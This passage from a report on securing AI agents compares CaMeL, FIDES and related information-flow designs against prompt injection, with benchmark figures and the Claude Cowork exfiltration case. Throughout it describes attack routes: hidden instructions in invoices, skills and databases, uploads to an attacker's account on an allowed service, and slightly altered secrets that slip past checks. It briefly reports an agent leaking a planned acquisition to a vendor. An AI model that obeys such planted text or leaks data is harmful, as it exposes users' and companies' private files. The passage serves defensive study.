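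CaMeL closes this gap by tracking where each piece of data came from. The planner turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted form of Python. An ordinary software interpreter runs the program and calls the tools. When a step requires understanding untrusted text, the interpreter gives the text to the quarantined model, which returns a value such as an address or a date.

As Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) explain in *CaMeLoT*, each value has labels that record its sources and who may read it. A value computed from several others inherits their restrictions. Before each tool call, a policy written as a small Python function checks the tool, the inputs and their labels, then allows or denies the call. In Bob's case, the address came from notes that a stranger could have edited, so the policy can stop the email or ask the user to approve it.

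### How FIDES lets the planner see some of the data

CaMeL's planner has to write the whole program before any results come in. The program can contain branches, but the agent can't add steps to it later. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, which instead chooses one action at a time, as ordinary agents do.

FIDES also labels the planner's context. When a tool returns data whose label is more restrictive than the context's, FIDES stores the data in a variable and gives the planner only the variable's name. The planner can pass the variable to another tool without reading the data, or have a quarantined model summarise it. It can also open the variable, but the context then takes on the data's label, which may cause the policy to block later actions.

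A planner sometimes needs to know a little about the data to decide what to do next. If the user wants a calendar entry for any meeting request in recent emails, for example, the planner has to know whether the emails contain a request. FIDES can limit the quarantined model's answer to yes or no. An attacker could still make that answer wrong but can't fit an instruction into it, so a policy may let the planner see it.

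### An invoice that asks for the payroll file

Suppose an accounts manager asks an agent to summarise this week's supplier invoices and email the result to the finance chief. A CaMeL planner might write this program:

```
invoices = find_invoices(period="this week")
summary = ask_quarantined_model("List supplier, amount and due date", invoices)
send_email(to=finance_chief, body=summary)
```

The finance chief's address comes from the company's own directory. There are two invoices, and the one from supplier B contains hidden text asking the agent to send the payroll file to an outside address. The labels might look like this:

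| Data | Origin | Who may read it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The manager's request | Trusted | Anyone |
| Finance chief's address | Trusted | Anyone |
| Invoice from supplier A | Untrusted | Finance team, supplier A |
| Invoice from supplier B | Untrusted | Finance team, supplier B |
| Summary of both invoices | Untrusted | Finance team |
| Payroll file | Trusted | Finance team |

The summary is untrusted because part of it came from outside. Its permitted readers are the people who may read both invoices:

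{finance team, supplier A} ∩ {finance team, supplier B} = {finance team}

The company gives its mail tool a policy with two rules, based on those in FIDES. First, the decision to send a message and the recipient's address must come from trusted data. Second, every recipient must be allowed to read the message's contents.

The summary passes both rules because the manager's request led to the email, the address came from the directory, and the finance chief belongs to the finance team. The policy doesn't require the body of the message to be trusted.

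In CaMeL, the hidden request never becomes a tool call because only the quarantined model reads it and no line of the program opens the payroll file. The attacker can still corrupt the summary, perhaps by changing an amount or leaving out an invoice, so the finance chief shouldn't assume the summary is accurate.

A FIDES planner might open the invoice and read the hidden text itself. If the text fools it, the planner can open the payroll file, because the manager has permission and reading the file sends nothing out. But when it tries to email the file to the outside address, the policy blocks the call. The decision to send it came from an untrusted context, which breaks the first rule, and the recipient isn't allowed to read payroll data, which breaks the second. The policy blocks the email even if no one recognises the hidden text as an attack.

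Suppose the manager makes a legitimate request: "Ask supplier B for a corrected invoice, using the email address printed on the current one." The policy blocks this too, because the address came from an untrusted document and the policy doesn't distinguish a supplier's real address from one an attacker inserted. The company could keep suppliers' addresses in a directory that only staff can edit, or the manager could approve the message after checking the address.

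*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a looser policy that lets an outgoing message through if it meets either rule. The payroll email would still be blocked because it breaks both. The request for a corrected invoice could pass if the system already knew that the printed address belonged to supplier B. But the policy would also let a trusted user send the payroll file to anyone, on purpose or by mistake.

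Reader labels can also prevent leaks that involve no attacker. In the software renewal test described earlier, an agent told a vendor about a planned acquisition. If the plan had carried a label limiting it to company staff, the second rule would have blocked the message. But the rule could also have blocked a harmless message, because the label spreads to whatever the model writes while the plan is in its context.

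### What the designs cost in completed tasks

Researchers usually test these designs on *AgentDojo* (2024), a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks and 629 security test cases. It simulates office email and files, banking, travel booking and the messaging service Slack. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) explains that software checks the simulated accounts after each run, for example for a sent email, so no model has to judge the result.

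Singh and Srinivasa (2026) report in *Where Agent Defenses Fail* that CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks, while an undefended agent completed 84%. Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o and published results for each setting.

| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack | Successful attacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary agent, no policies | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 152 |
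| Ordinary agent with labels and policies | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 0 |
| FIDES, policies off | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% | 21 |
| FIDES, policies on | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 0 |

The attack counts exclude cases that Costa and colleagues judged harmless or wrongly scored. Before these exclusions, the benchmark recorded three successful attacks against FIDES with policies enabled.

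Costa and colleagues say that FIDES completes 8% more tasks than a basic planner that has to obey the same policies. But it completes far fewer than an undefended agent, about 52% compared with 82% when the four settings are weighted by their number of tasks. A better model reduces the loss. FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks with OpenAI's o1, instead of 41%.

The perfect security result is also partly due to how the researchers assigned the labels. They marked a data field as untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark used it. A company doesn't know in advance which fields an attacker will use, so it has to either mark more fields as untrusted, which means the agent completes fewer tasks, or risk missing a field that an attacker uses.

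Later tests of CaMeL have generally found that it protects strongly against attacks but reduces task completion more than the original figures suggest. *SecureClaw* (2026) tested an adapted version in which none of the 629 attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reran the banking tasks. With its policies on, CaMeL blocked every attack in the runs that finished and completed 18 of 48 task runs (37.5%), about half its rate with them off. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared ten defences on five models, using attacks adapted to each defence. CaMeL was the most effective overall but caused the largest drop in completed tasks on four of the five models.

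These tests used different models and software from the original. Banking is also an unusually hard setting for CaMeL, because many of its tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. But the results vary so much that a company can't assume it would lose only seven percentage points. It would have to test the design on its own tasks, with the policies it intends to use.

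Garby and colleagues also worked out how much of CaMeL's protection comes from each part. In 97 of the 144 combinations of banking task and attack, the attack needs a step that a program written from the user's request wouldn't contain. Separating the planner from the data generally defeats these attacks without any policy. The other 47 combinations need labels and policies, because the program already contains a call that the attacker could misuse. Separation alone can also fail. When a user asked the agent to follow a file's instructions exactly, the planner wrote a program that could carry out whatever the file contained, which an attacker could exploit if policies were off.

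Their own agent lets its planner declare a piece of data trusted before reading it. The agent completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL did without policies, and stopped all but two of 1,296 attacks. In both successful attacks, the user had asked the agent to pay whatever a file said to pay, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. An equivalent office request would be "send the auditors whatever their letter asks for". Labeling the letter as external wouldn't establish whether the auditors wrote it.

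Employees can reduce this risk by making precise requests. Ma and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's tasks by how much the user let outside content decide. The benchmark's standard attack on an undefended GPT-4o mini succeeded 87.5% of the time when that content determined what the agent should do, and 43.3% to 63.9% of the time when the user had at least named the action.

CaMeL lowers task completion less for more capable models. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested it on 112 professional tasks in which one agent delegates work to others. Completion fell by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. They ran CaMeL without any policies, so the drop would probably be larger in real use.

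CaMeL also costs more to run. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that it used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an undefended agent on the median AgentDojo task. A company might accept the extra cost for an agent that can email customer files, but not for one that only drafts text.

### Where the guarantee stops

Peters-Gill and colleagues found that an attack can succeed even when every agent in a group uses CaMeL. In their example, an attacker had planted text in a database. A main agent got job applicants' details from the database agent and asked a notification agent to send a colleague a summary. The main agent's planner never saw the planted text, but its program copied the summary into the instruction for the notification agent. That agent treated the instruction as its user's request, so its planner read the planted text and added an email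 to an outside address.

Text lost its labels when one agent passed it to the next. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by giving agents separate channels for instructions and data, and keeping the labels attached to the data. Across five models, the average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent used CaMeL on its own, and 0.0% with the separate channels. The same problem could affect the invoice summary. If the finance chief's own agent treats a colleague's email as trusted, text from supplier B's invoice can reach that agent's planner.

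CaMeL also misses some ways a program can reveal a secret. It adds a secrecy label to a variable only when code that changes the variable runs. Garby and colleagues point out that if a secret causes that code to be skipped, the variable keeps its public label, even though its unchanged value reveals something about the secret. An attacker would need the planner to write a program with this flaw, so it weakens CaMeL's guarantee but isn't an easy way to steal a client list. FIDES has a similar, acknowledged limit. It blocks direct copying of secret data, but not what an observer could infer from the agent's choice of actions.

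The designs are harder to use when an agent works by viewing a screen and clicking, because a click has no fixed meaning for a policy to check. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner write a program with many branches for what might appear on the screen. Their system kept up to 57% of the performance of the best commercial models. Planted text couldn't add new actions, but a fake button could still make the agent take the wrong branch, for example to a malicious website.

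### Training, filters and approval by a person

Training a model to resist attacks barely reduces the number of tasks it completes for the user, and it has made some models very resistant to familiar attacks. In Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests, the attacks succeeded 0.0% of the time against an undefended GPT-5.5 and 1.5% against Claude Fable 5. *APPA* (2026) left AgentDojo out of its evaluation partly because current models already resist its fixed attacks. CaMeL can hardly improve on those results, so AgentDojo is a poor test of whether a company with a recent model needs CaMeL.

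The better reason to use such a design is that a model that resists one set of attacks can fail against another, as Claude Opus 5 did, and attackers can write new ones. If an agent has access to customer files, a policy that still works after the model is fooled is worth using even if the agent completes fewer tasks. An agent that reads only public web pages can leak much less, so training may be enough.

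Filters are meant to remove planted instructions before the model reads them. Microsoft's injection classifier does this for Copilot. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) and Ma and colleagues both found that filters that pass fixed tests can fail against attackers who adapt. Filters can also remove text the agent needs. With two of the filters Ma and colleagues tested, agents completed a quarter to a half fewer ordinary tasks on every model tested.

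If a person can approve actions that a policy would otherwise refuse, the agent can complete many of the tasks the policy would have blocked. *Flowsh* (2026), a system that applies information-flow control to an agent's command line, completed 88.2% of knowledge tasks with approvals and 58.8% without them. A third of the tasks it could complete therefore depended on a person's approval.

People who get too many approval requests start approving them without reading them. Willison worries about this and says even he has trouble thinking through security policies. Labels can reduce the number of requests by letting the agent ask only about actions that break a policy. Kolluri and colleagues counted the approvals needed across the AgentDojo tasks that agents completed using OpenAI's o3-mini. An ordinary agent that asked before every consequential action needed about 48. The same agent with labels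 needed 32, and FIDES needed 19, with similar completion rates.

Kolluri and colleagues then built PRUDENTIA, a version of FIDES whose planner knows the policies and tries to avoid breaking them. It completed 59.1% of tasks without any user approvals, compared with 50.1% for FIDES and 24.3% for the ordinary agent. It can also ask the user to vouch for a document instead of approving each action based on it, so an email that lists ten things to do can require one approval instead of ten.

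That saves time but makes the one approval much more important. A manager who vouches for supplier B's invoice may also be vouching for text she can't see, and the agent can then act on that text as if she had written it. When she approves a specific email, she can at least see the outside address and the attached payroll file. A company should allow this kind of blanket approval only for documents whose full text the user can see. Kolluri and colleagues assume in their tests that people approve correctly and leave the design of approval screens to later work.

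### Limits on outbound traffic and the Claude Cowork case

A company can also limit which addresses its agent can contact. This requires no labels and no change to the model, and it stopped every attempted theft in the link preview experiment described earlier.

An agent restricted to approved addresses can still leak data if outsiders can receive data at one of them. In January 2026, Anthropic released a preview of Claude Cowork, an agent that works with files on the user's computer. By default, it could contact only a short list of domains. Two days after the launch, PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* demonstrated a way to steal files using only domains on that list. Willison (2026) explains that the list included Anthropic's own programming interface, where any customer can store files. Hidden instructions made the agent upload the user's files to the attacker's account there.

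The attack on Claude Cowork began with a document disguised as an agent skill, which the user had added, according to The Decoder's *Claude Cowork hit with file-stealing prompt injection days after Anthropic's launch*. Apostol (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection* that the theft needed no further approval from the user, and that Anthropic acknowledged the risk and was updating the virtual machine in which Cowork runs.

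The Copilot attacks through Teams and Bing also used approved services, but those services passed the data to an outside server. In the Cowork attack, the data never had to leave Anthropic's systems, so blocking onward requests would not have helped. The control had to check which account would receive the files. A company can do this by sending the agent's traffic through a gateway that accepts only the company's own account at each service. Labels also need to specify the account, because a FIDES policy that listed only "Anthropic" as a permitted reader would have allowed the upload.

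Singh and Srinivasa studied this problem in a small experiment with one open model. Their coding agent sometimes had to upload a status report to an approved service, and planted text contained an instruction to include a secret. When they cut off the network completely, no attack succeeded, but the agent couldn't upload anything, so it completed only 6 of 8 legitimate runs in one set and 12 of 24 in another. When they let a separate program deliver requests to the approved service, the agent could upload reports again, but attacks also succeeded again. They concluded that approving where a message goes doesn't approve what it contains.

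They then checked each upload for lines copied from the secret file. This check allowed all the legitimate uploads, but two attacks got past it by slightly changing the secret's form. Specifying exactly what a report could contain worked better. The first version blocked both attacks they tried but also rejected two legitimate reports with unusual formatting. A version that ignored formatting differences accepted the legitimate reports and still blocked the attacks. With only 16 runs, this is weak evidence of how well such a check would resist a determined attacker. This kind of check also suits status reports, which have a predictable form, much better than ordinary business email.

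### Malicious tools and stolen tokens

CaMeL and FIDES protect against untrusted data, but they assume the tools are not malicious. Costa and colleagues treat tool descriptions as trusted, and Kolluri and colleagues explicitly exclude attacks that hide instructions in them. An attacker who can write a tool's description can therefore put text directly into the planner's input.

A tool can also steal data that the policy correctly lets it have. Suppose the company in the invoice example had installed postmark-mcp. The planner writes the right program, the finance chief is allowed to read the summary, and the policy approves the email, but the tool also sends a copy to its author. The interpreter checks the recipient before it runs the tool and can't detect what the tool's code does afterwards. The company has to prevent this by vetting its tools.

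Labels can still limit what a malicious tool receives. If the policy lets a currency converter receive only amounts and currency codes, the tool can't get the client list from the agent. But if the tool runs on the employee's computer, it may be able to read the list from the disk, so the company also has to restrict its access to files.

A stolen token bypasses these designs completely. The planner, labels and policies are part of the agent's software, which doesn't run when a thief uses the token from another computer. The Drift thieves, for example, sent their requests straight to Salesforce without going through any customer's agent. The service that holds the data has to provide the protection, through the limits on app grants and tokens described earlier.
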